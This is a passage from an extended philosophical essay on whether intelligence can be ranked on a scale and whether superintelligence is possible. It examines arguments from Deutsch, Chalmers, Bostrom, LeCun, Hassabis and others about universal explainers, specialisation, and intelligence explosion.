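Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, disputes the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. He criticizes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Brock borrows a test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that the instances of a true quantity are related "both ordinally and additively". Length passes this test because two one-metre rods laid end to end measure two metres. Nobody has shown that a person's intelligence is made up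 of two smaller intelligences in this way.

Brock argues well against Altman's formula, but his argument does not show that minds cannot be ranked. His example is the Mohs scale, where hardness rises about fourfold from corundum to diamond but only doubles in the step below. Although these steps are unequal, diamond is still the hardest mineral on the scale.

### Strange intelligence and surprising errors

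Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to drop the sequence that runs from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some things and falls well short at others. They note that many autistic people object to the idea of the savant, and instead use "familiar intelligence" for intelligence that resembles ours and "strange intelligence" for intelligence that doesn't. Familiarity comes in degrees, so a dog is more familiar than an octopus. It can also be outward, in what a system does, or inward, in how it does it. Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity.

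The distinction affects what we should expect to see as machines improve. On a linear scale, a machine must pass through our level to get above us, as a climber must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit. It need not resemble us at that point, because its strengths and weaknesses could differ from ours and still add up to the same total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and say that there is no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. If they are right, a machine could go from plainly behind us to ahead of us in most respects without ever seeming human. Schneider warns that anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

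This view also changes how we should interpret an AI's mistakes. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier that was right about the original will mislabel the new version. Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. This counts against the view of some critics that such errors prove the program never learned what the objects were. The program has a method that usually works, but it fails in different cases from ours.

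When a classifier confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle, as no person would, Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer only that it has a blind spot. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats this blind spot as evidence that they lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system can do much else.

They are right about the inference but too critical of the linear model. They think that, under this model, one egregious mistake would prove that a system is nowhere near our level. That follows only if a system's place on the scale determines which tasks it can do. This is true of a perfectly general agent, but people with the same *g* can differ in which tasks they can do. A blind spot may still matter a great deal even if it isn't evidence about general intelligence. For example, a self-driving car that overlooks one kind of obstacle is dangerous no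 matter how well it reads road signs.

It is harder to say how much such gaps would hold back a very capable system. The newsletter AGI Friday reports an exchange with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who expects even highly skilled AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for them. He also expects them to learn to work around their weaknesses, just as people who can't see in the dark turn on a light. But he thinks a system that attempts something very big will still run into trouble with tasks it is bad at. In his view, this leaves disaster from AI possible but likely to look weirder than most people picture it.

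Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't expect all-round superintelligence. They predict that as long as AI has a different architecture from ours, people will probably keep some advantages, even over machines that are extremely proficient at the tasks professors pride themselves on. Different designs are a reason to expect profiles of different shapes, but profiles can differ in shape without crossing. Machine A's profile, with nine out of ten in every subject, had a different shape from the person's and was higher everywhere. An argument against weights can't show whether the profiles of future machines will keep crossing those of people.

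### One set of results, two readings

Oldenburg and colleagues trace many disputes in AI research to this disagreement about what intelligence is. Those they call intelligence realists believe that a single universal capacity exists, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists deny all three claims. Most researchers never state a position. Some mix the two, for example by believing in a universal capacity but testing each skill separately because no good universal test exists.

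Realists and pluralists interpret the same results differently. Language models improve along smooth curves, known as scaling laws, as developers make them larger and train them on more data. When one method improves on many kinds of task at once, realists take this as a sign that the models are converging on general intelligence. In 2023, researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI, and regarded its weakness at planning as a missing component that engineers could add. Pluralists see a large collection of statistical patterns that now covers more of the tests people have written, and attribute the models' failures to a basic mismatch with human thought. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against treating each advance as a first step towards general intelligence, quoting an engineer who compared this to saying that the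 first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

Realists and pluralists also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. A realist may see a leap in reasoning, while pluralists point out that pass-or-fail scoring can make steady progress look like a leap. For example, a model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 95 percent per digit, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. If accuracy per digit rises gradually between these levels, a test that accepts only perfect answers will show almost no improvement at first and then a rapid rise.

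Arithmetic can settle that dispute in a particular case, and evidence can also bear on the larger dispute. A system that gets better at one kind of task should usually get better at unrelated ones if there is a universal capacity, but often won't if there are only separate skills.

Oldenburg and colleagues' main example of pluralism is the desert ant. It lives on featureless ground and finds its way home by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. In a forest full of obstacles, this method would work very badly, and steering by landmarks would work much better. Each method is best in its own setting. The realist, they argue, must either give up the idea of a universal best or let it vary with the setting, in which case it is no longer universal.

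A realist can answer that the ant and the forest animal are solving one problem, planning a good path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a description imposed from outside and that the ant has no such problem. The paper rather weakens this reply by describing the ants as following chemical gradients, which is not the method it described earlier. An ant that adds up distances and directions to find its way home does seem to be solving a problem about paths. The example also poses little difficulty for Legg and Hutter, who never expected one fixed routine to be best everywhere. Their ideal agent works out what kind of environment it is in and acts accordingly. The example does show that an animal can be excellent in its own habitat and hopeless elsewhere, so its rank will depend on how often we test it in forests.

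Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism, taken to its conclusion, creates a problem for itself. If we can judge a mind only in its own niche, every species that has survived is intelligent, and they write that "a concept that applies to everything explains nothing." They suggest that pluralists turn to other properties, such as how efficient an agent is, how innovative it is compared with others, and how dangerous it is to them. These all involve comparing agents, and many people who worry about superintelligence were already concerned with the last one.

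The philosopher Tim Crane reaches a similar position from the way we use the word "intelligent". In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he says that it is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational". We use it to judge how well someone has done something cognitive, and the judgement depends on the context. A person who reasons poorly in mathematics may have a sharp insight into other people, which we also call intelligence. On this view, intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover and engineers to copy. Crane concludes that there is no scale with David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and therefore no superintelligence and no singularity.

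The last step goes too far. "Good at chess" is also a term of evaluation, and chess has no hidden nature of the kind Crane means, yet programs are better at it than any person. Crane accepts that there are real questions about what human cognitive capacities are. Someone who agreed with him about "intelligence" could still ask whether a machine might exceed all of those capacities, which is close to how Bostrom defined superintelligence.

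### Whether specialists must win

Another argument is that although we can compare minds, no single mind could be best at everything. Kelly thinks that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none. He concludes that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

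Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make the technical case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots, and dispute Demis Hassabis's claim that the brain is general in principle. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but they ask, "Is Magnus actually any good at chess?" He looks good to us because people in general are bad at chess, but he is not good compared with a modern program, which is no longer particularly difficult to write.

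They also argue that because human intelligence is not general, AGI is a poor name for a machine that matches it. In their view, no machine could be good at everything, because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks would leave almost nothing for each. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support, though the theorem has little bearing on tasks with patterns in them. They add that training one system on many tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity, and they conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein structures and folding laundry should be given to separate systems.

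Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This gives a clear unit for one task but not for several. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in a month, while another needs a day for chess and a week for the law. We can't say which learns faster overall without deciding how much each subject counts. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined and expect others to settle it, for instance by economic value or social agreement. Settling it would again require the kind of weights that pluralists find arbitrary.

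The proposal is strikingly ambitious for one made by critics of generality, since its goal for the field is to outperform humans. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would, once it had learned them, come very near to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

Their argument about specialists doesn't rule this out. Even if a general system always loses to the best specialised program at folding proteins, it only has to beat people to surpass us, and the human brain must also handle many different tasks. A machine could also contain its own specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues describe models that send each query to a specialised part of the network, and they recommend combining separate experts into larger systems. Programs are easier to combine than physical machines, so Kelly's two centuries of machinery are a weak guide. Trade-offs may still make such a system expensive,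 or mediocre at a few things.

### Larger than a human

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated April Fools' Day, applies the pluralist argument to size instead of intelligence. It says that a machine "as large as a human" could match us in height, weight, volume, or even the logarithm of girth times the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and humans vary on all of them. A footnote concedes that lamp posts already exceed us in one narrow dimension, but the paper argues that any future machine will surely be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others, so predictions of larger-than-human machines have no clear meaning.

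A container ship is larger than a person in height, weight and volume, so we can call it larger without choosing among those measures. The parody shows that having many measures doesn't make a comparison meaningless, but it can't show that any machine will exceed people in every mental ability. Height, weight and volume tend to increase together when we build bigger things, and whether mental abilities do too is part of the dispute. Present machines might exceed people in some abilities but not others, as a lamp post is taller than a person but narrower.

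AGI Friday uses the parody to argue that the objection that intelligence has many dimensions is a quibble. AI is becoming more capable overall, its author writes, and we can define AGI as the point at which we no longer find ways it falls short of us. That point may be hard to date, but so is the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimp. The author concedes that even an adult human isn't smarter than a chimp in every way, but argues that chimps' few advantages stop mattering because people can irrigate deserts, wipe out diseases and drive a car on the moon, and because chimps survive only if people let them.

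This reply is more useful than the definition it replaces because it doesn't require a machine to be better than people at everything. A machine could be worse than people at reading faces or catching softballs and still be better at everything that decides who gets their way.

Defenders of the idea of superintelligence now also say that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) criticised Bostrom's book and took him to treat intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom had claimed less than this. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explicitly deny that intelligence is a simple scalar quantity in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*,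 an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also accept that more computing power may not always bring more intelligence, that more intelligence may not always bring more power, and that progress can stall.

Those who think machines could far surpass us argue that this could happen even if minds can't be put in a single order. They accept that limits and bottlenecks exist, but see no reason why these should all lie just above the human range, and they note that biological brains have limitations that machines don't share. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and human intelligence has many faults, yet people reached the moon and left chimpanzees far behind. A similar gap could open between machines and us. Pluralists have good arguments against an exact universal ranking of minds, but the gap between people and chimpanzees doesn't depend on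 such a ranking. The comparison doesn't show whether engineers can build a machine that far ahead of us, which depends on what machines can do and how far they can improve.

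## The view that human minds are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that no machine could surpass people the way people surpass chimpanzees. People can explain things, which chimpanzees can't do, and in his view there is no further ability of that kind for a machine to gain. A machine might think faster than we do and remember more, but we could give ourselves the same speed and memory.

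Deutsch made this case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which a forum thread, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes at length. He returned to it in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, his essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, and in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Computers are universal. Any computer with the right small set of basic operations can carry out every computation that any other computer can, and the brain is such a computer.
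2. People are universal explainers. A person can follow or create any explanation that any other mind can.
3. The only differences left between minds are therefore speed and memory.
4. Technology can add both to people.
5. No mind can therefore be superior to ours in kind.

The theory of computation supports the claim about computers. Deutsch told the investor Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that he has proved that if quantum theory is true, Turing's conjecture holds in physics, which means that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. A brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate one. The argument also depends on the converse, that a brain can do whatever a computer can. This is true because anyone with enough paper and patience can carry out a program's instructions one at a time.

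Deutsch argues that even if some thoughts need a special part of the brain, such as one for love or mathematical insight, someone born without that part could have it added. He reasons that any such part works by exchanging electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the same signals and doses would do the same job.

Deutsch makes his case for universal explainers in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If we lack only speed and memory, Deutsch writes, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If we lack something that no automation could supply, Deutsch argues, then Rees is saying that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers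 no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

### Running a program and understanding an explanation

Deutsch distinguishes being able to run any program from being able to understand any explanation. He told Naval that his own computer could probably run an AGI today if he knew how to write the program. That computer is already universal in the first sense, but it understands nothing. He also thinks an ape's brain could probably hold a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. On this account, people differ from apes and today's computers in their software.

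Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, which people do by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. He calls people universal in this sense, meaning that "We can get to any idea" and judge whether it is good. An aeronautical engineer can wonder whether to make wings out of paper and reject the idea without building anything. Evolution can't skip ahead like this, because every creature on the way to a new design has to survive.

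DragonGod's forum post *Why do people think humans are stupid* similarly argues that people are "universal learners" and that no mind can be above us in kind. A common rebuttal is that an ant's brain may be a universal computer too, yet nobody expects ants to learn calculus. One reply in the discussion is that universal learning depends on the software, not the neurons. This answers the objection about ants, but it also means that the theory of computation can't establish the claim about people. Turing's work tells us which programs a brain could run, given enough time and memory, but not whether the program a human brain does run can reach every explanation.

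The claim that people are universal explainers therefore depends on the reply to Rees, but that reply is hasty. Rees suggested only that some things may be beyond our brains, not beyond every brain. If some other mind could explain what we can't, the world would still be explicable and nothing in it would be supernatural. Chimpanzees are already in this position, since humans can explain many things that they can't.

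Deutsch would say that chimpanzees don't explain anything, and that minds gained the ability to explain everything in one step, a "jump to universality". Number systems show how such a jump can happen. Some can write numbers only up to a limit, while others can write any whole number. But as one of DragonGod's commenters points out, a system that can write every whole number can't necessarily write fractions. Human explanation might likewise be universal for one purpose but inadequate for another.

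In the book, Deutsch is fairly tentative about this. He grants that there could be intermediate levels of universality, and he assumes a single jump because he knows of no plausible argument for several. He told Patel that the burden of proof is on anyone who says something is impossible, who has to explain why, as mathematicians can for undecidable propositions. Rees has not given such an explanation. But Deutsch also has no account of how explanation works that implies people can reach every idea, and he told Naval that nothing can be proved about AGI until we have a theory of it. The fact that nobody can name an explanation we could never grasp doesn't help his case either, since we couldn't name one even if there were many.

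### Finite memory and finite lives

Strictly speaking, people aren't universal computers, because their memory is finite. *Turing Complete*, a Middlesex University lecture note, describes a universal computer as a machine with a finite number of states and an infinite tape. Finite memory can make even a simple task impossible. A device with three bits of memory can count up to seven open brackets in a formula but not eight, however long it runs.

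A person who loses track of a count can write it down. One defender of Deutsch in the forum thread argues that we don't need infinite memory because we can make more whenever we need it. Real computers can do no better, so our limited memory doesn't put them in a class above us. Deutsch says no computer could simulate the whole universe, because it would run out of memory and time.

DragonGod accepts that some concepts are too large for human working memory, but expects notes and laptops to make up for this. They often do, because mathematicians can divide a long proof into lemmas and think about one at a time. It is harder to give a reader more time. If a machine proved a theorem in ten million lines, someone who read a line a minute for eight hours every day would need 57 years to finish, and would have forgotten most of it by then. In any fixed system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic,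 some short theorems have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime. Whether a reader could understand such a proof would then depend on how much time they had.

A problem can be computable and still take too long to solve. Deutsch's own example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10^30 possible trips. A computer checking a billion a second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe to try them all. But a method published in 1962, which builds the best long routes out of the best short ones, takes about a trillion steps. The same computer, with ample memory, could finish those in a quarter of an hour.

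Besides speed and memory, minds can differ in how good their methods are, or in how many bad guesses they make before a good one, and Deutsch's third step leaves this out. He could reply that a machine with a better method can explain it to us, and then we have it too. That is true of each method already found, but a machine that kept finding better methods first would stay ahead of us.

### Differences in software

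Patel pressed Deutsch on whether all people are universal explainers. He cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 percent of Americans were at the lowest level, unable to do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch thinks they could, given the right changes in their interests and culture, unless they have brain damage. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate a few generations ago, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that much of the difference between people is inborn. Deutsch answered that some trait nobody has identified might lead adults to treat both twins alike. This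 is possible, but he doesn't say what the trait is or how it would work, though he expects that kind of explanation from people who claim that something is impossible.

One of DragonGod's commenters asked whether people become universal learners at an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. If the boundary is sharp, someone should be able to say roughly where it is, and if it is blurred, there may be room for minds more universal than ours. Deutsch answers that everyone without brain damage is on the same side of the boundary, which avoids both problems if he is right about software.

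Animals raise a similar difficulty. Patel has since written that the hypothesis "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid." In the interview, he described a cat that works out how to open a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the handle, which looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch attributes this to a very sophisticated genetic program for moving through unfamiliar surroundings, like the one that lets a wolf dodge trees it has never seen. He says that cats can do this but can't tell stories.

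Even if Deutsch is right about all of this, his account of people counts against his third step. People with the same kind of mind and similar brains differ enormously in what they can do, often for life, and he attributes most of the difference to software. A machine could have better software than any of us in the same sense, without having a different kind of mind.

### Whether tools make us understand

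Machines may run on ever better hardware, but Deutsch argues that the same technology will speed up human thought. We have used tools to think since we invented writing and tallying, and he says that differences in speed and memory "can be equalized by technology". Patel doubts that we can expand human brains so easily. It also matters whether the new hardware works beside the brain or becomes part of it.

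Suppose a machine calculates that a bridge will fail in a certain wind, and an engineer passes the result on. She knows that the bridge will fail, but not why. If someone proposed a heavier deck, she would need the machine to run a new calculation. If she had studied the reasoning, she could say what the change would do, and she might notice a mistake in the original calculation. So relaying a result isn't the same as understanding it, and Deutsch should agree, since he defines thinking by the creation of explanations.

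A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* suggests that if Einstein's pencil did part of the work, the understanding may belong to the person and pencil together. The commenter compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Einstein was in a better position than the man in the room, because the important results went back into his head and he could reason further with them. The commenter also imagines teaching the rules of Boolean logic to a kindergarten child, who could carry out every step but would have no idea what the steps were for.

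The same commenter accepts that if new hardware were added to his brain slowly and smoothly enough, he might come to treat it as part of his own mind, and that this later self could understand anything. Deutsch's reply is much more convincing for this case than for the engineer. But it compares a machine with people who have been rebuilt to keep up with it, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to surpass people as they are. The reply also leaves open how long technology would take to close the gap.

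### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that our generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't remember enough positions to search the tree of possible moves. He had made a milder version of the point in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called human intelligence "quite specialized".

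Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, which he takes as the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he described both human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines". Even if Magnus Carlsen does not play perfect chess, Hassabis finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

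Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, disputed this view in a 2026 paper. They deny that people have either universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter understand it, or general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, which they take to mean being able to adapt to any computable task. Even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they don't think is obvious, our memory, time and attention are finite, so we can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

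People can certainly learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. Consider rules that turn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, or about 10^308. Almost none of them has a pattern, so almost all can be learned only by memorising a table of results. With sixty questions, each table would have about a billion billion entries. But no machine could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules either, so the count doesn't show that people are more specialised than machines. The count also includes a vast number of rules that nobody would want to learn. Researchers at MIT's Poggio Lab argue that the functions we do aim to learn are efficiently computable, and that the structure this gives them makes them learnable in principle.

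LeCun's chess example is better evidence than the count, since even Carlsen is no match for a modern program. Hassabis has shown that people can learn and invent things evolution did not prepare them for. He hasn't shown that they could learn anything computable, because the comparison with Turing machines only concerns what a brain could run. The two positions are compatible if we drop the word "general". Human abilities are very broad, and a machine could do much better at least at some of them.

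### The same kind of mind, with far greater results

Even if Deutsch is right that no mind can be superior to ours in kind, a machine that thought like a good physicist but a million times faster would do in a day what would take the physicist about 2,700 years. A person could in principle follow everything it did, but in a war or a race for a patent, the explanation would come too late to help. One of DragonGod's commenters gives the example of a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. The two have the same kind of mind, and the lord could learn the recipe in an afternoon, but he doesn't understand what is happening to him.

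If David Deutsch's account of human history is right, knowing what kind of mind someone has tells us very little about how much they will achieve. He told Sana Labs, in *David Deutsch*, that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have been able to create explanatory knowledge, because they made technology that would have been impossible without it. Yet in his essay for *Possible Minds*, he describes hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nothing improved, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas. On this account, minds that could already explain things made almost no progress for most of their history, then built quantum computers under better conditions.

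He does give reasons to expect a smaller gap between machines and people. An AGI that copied itself would have to share its computer with the copy or pay for a second computer, so he doesn't expect the number of AGIs to explode. He also expects people to use whatever hardware AGIs use. These predictions about costs and timing could be wrong even if every person is a universal explainer.

Sam Altman once asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. In his terms, the model would be a person, with the same kind of mind as the physicists who had failed for decades to solve the problem. If it also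 outdid the best people in every other field, it would meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

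## The view that minds far above the best humans are possible

Good and those who followed him think that machines could both think faster than we do and have a better kind of mind. They argue that the human brain shows that ordinary matter can produce general intelligence, and that we have no reason to think our brains are the best arrangement of that matter. They conclude that a machine running the right algorithms would exceed the human range. Deutsch accepts that a machine might think faster, but denies that it could have a better kind of mind.

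### Chalmers's three premises

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers set out the argument so that critics would have to say which step they reject. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" if it is a superintelligence. The premises are:

1. People will create AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
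3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. He thinks a lack of will is the most likely defeater.

Chalmers's main support for the first premise is brain emulation, a simulation of a brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts, and that a simulation that behaves like a person will be as intelligent as one. Some critics replied that the brain may be too complex for this. In a later response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers allowed a century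 for simulating individual cells and their connections, a second century for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are rough, intuitive estimates.

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without planning, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, anyone wondering how easily it evolves would have to live on one of those planets, so our existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Chalmers now gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

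Chalmers's second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce cleverer children. Brain emulation isn't either, because a more exact copy of a brain is still only as clever as that brain. But programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers expects that AI will either come from an extendible method or soon help people find one. To reject this premise, a critic would have to hold that human intelligence is close to a limit, either on minds in general or on what people can design.

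If the first two premises are true, a machine could stand above the best human minds. The third is needed only for a machine *far* above them, and it is the hardest to defend. It assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose we can measure intelligence on a ratio scale and each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, intelligence will have grown a hundredfold. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain will never exceed about 21 percent.

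Chalmers defends proportionality with the example of Alan Turing. He writes that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped give us the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to results, but not that the gains compound, because Turing didn't design a mind more capable than his own.

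A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody that illustrates the problem. If we could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, it could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers replies that the capacity of pupils' brains may limit what teaching can achieve, whereas the designers of a machine can change the machine. He concedes that he has no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible. He was also disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on proportionality.

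### Gödel's theorem and machine consciousness

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose reject the claim that a computation can reproduce what a brain does. They rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any system of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which in effect states that the system can't prove G. If the system is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that every computer program corresponds to such a system, and that we can see that its G is true although the program can't prove it. He concluded that no program could be equivalent to a human mind.

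The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that we can see only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove that too. To assert G, we would have to know that the system never contradicts itself. We may know this about a simple set of axioms, but a program that reproduced a mathematician's whole brain would be far too complicated for the mathematician to check. It might well be inconsistent, since people often hold contradictory beliefs, and in that case Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

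Chalmers has another answer, which works even if Penrose is right. Penrose thinks that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that these processes are physical. Engineers could therefore try to build a device that uses them, and Chalmers's argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. The argument would face a more serious problem if something nonphysical controlled the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that this happens.

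The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected that an ordinary computer could never create a superintelligence, because it could never create a system able to compute what ordinary computers can't. Chalmers replies that mice, apes, average people and Einstein can all belong to the same computational class, despite enormous differences in intelligence. A machine could be far above Einstein and still belong to that class. A machine with a gap like the one Lucas describes would miss certain truths about its own axioms, but it could still be better than any person at physics or military planning.

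Other critics, such as John Searle in his Chinese room argument, grant that a machine could behave just like a person but deny that it would have a mind. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table, which seems unintelligent however good its conversation is. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but he doesn't need to refute them here, because he stipulates that "intelligence" refers only to what a system does. If a machine designs a vaccine, the vaccine will work whether or not the machine was conscious. Doubts about consciousness may affect how we should treat such a machine, but they don't matter when comparing performance.

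### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes three ways in which a mind could be far above ours. The first, a speed superintelligence, does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times our speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The second, a collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

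Adding more minds may help less than this suggests. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* points out that Europe produced Newton with a small fraction of today's population, and estimates that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. The commenter attributes the fall to science being unable to absorb so much work, while others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If either explanation is right, 700,000 Einsteins would achieve much less than 700,000 times what one would.

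Speed and numbers also help with different tasks. Suppose two jobs would each take one person a thousand hours. The first divides into a thousand separate pieces, but each step of the second depends on the one before. A team of a thousand people could finish the first job in an hour but would still need a thousand hours for the second. A single mind ten times as fast as a person would need a hundred hours for each. The team is faster at the first job and the fast mind at the second, so neither is better overall, but each beats the lone worker on at least one job and is no slower on the other. In *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject, Bostrom accepts that there "may be no definite ordering" of what the three forms can do directly, so the book describes a partial order, in which some minds can't be ranked against each other.

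Quality superintelligence is the form that Deutsch thinks impossible. Bostrom defines it as at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", which leaves "smarter" unexplained. He admits that the idea is murky and tries to clarify it by comparing us with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, orderly societies, but none of these animals has complex language, which even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have. Speed and numbers can't account for this difference, so it must come partly from how our brains are organised.

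His other comparison is with people who lack one particular ability. People with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise a simple tune, though they are otherwise mostly normal. Extra general processing power wouldn't necessarily help them, because recognising tunes depends on specialised circuits. Bostrom infers that all humans may lack certain other talents, and that a machine with those talents could gain enormously from them, even with no more computing power than a brain.

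We can rank some minds by quality without a scale. Imagine two people who are identical except that only one can recognise tunes. We can rank that person's mind higher without deciding how much music matters. In the same way, a mind with all our abilities and one more would rank above ours. We could say that one mind is higher in quality than another if it can solve every problem the other can, plus some that the other couldn't solve with any practical amount of extra time or any number of helpers. Bostrom has something like this in mind when he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

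This definition doesn't cover "vastly". Bostrom says that a new set of mental modules would make us superintelligent if it gave us an advantage comparable to language. A new talent as minor as humming presumably wouldn't. We have to judge how much each talent lets its owner do to tell these cases apart, which brings back a little of the weighting problem. Bostrom also describes quality superintelligence as at least as superior to us as we are to chimpanzees, which needs an interval scale, as Chalmers's comparison with a mouse did. The definition also can't rank a machine against us if it has a talent we lack but is missing one of ours, because its profile crosses ours.

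### Whether evolution stopped near a ceiling

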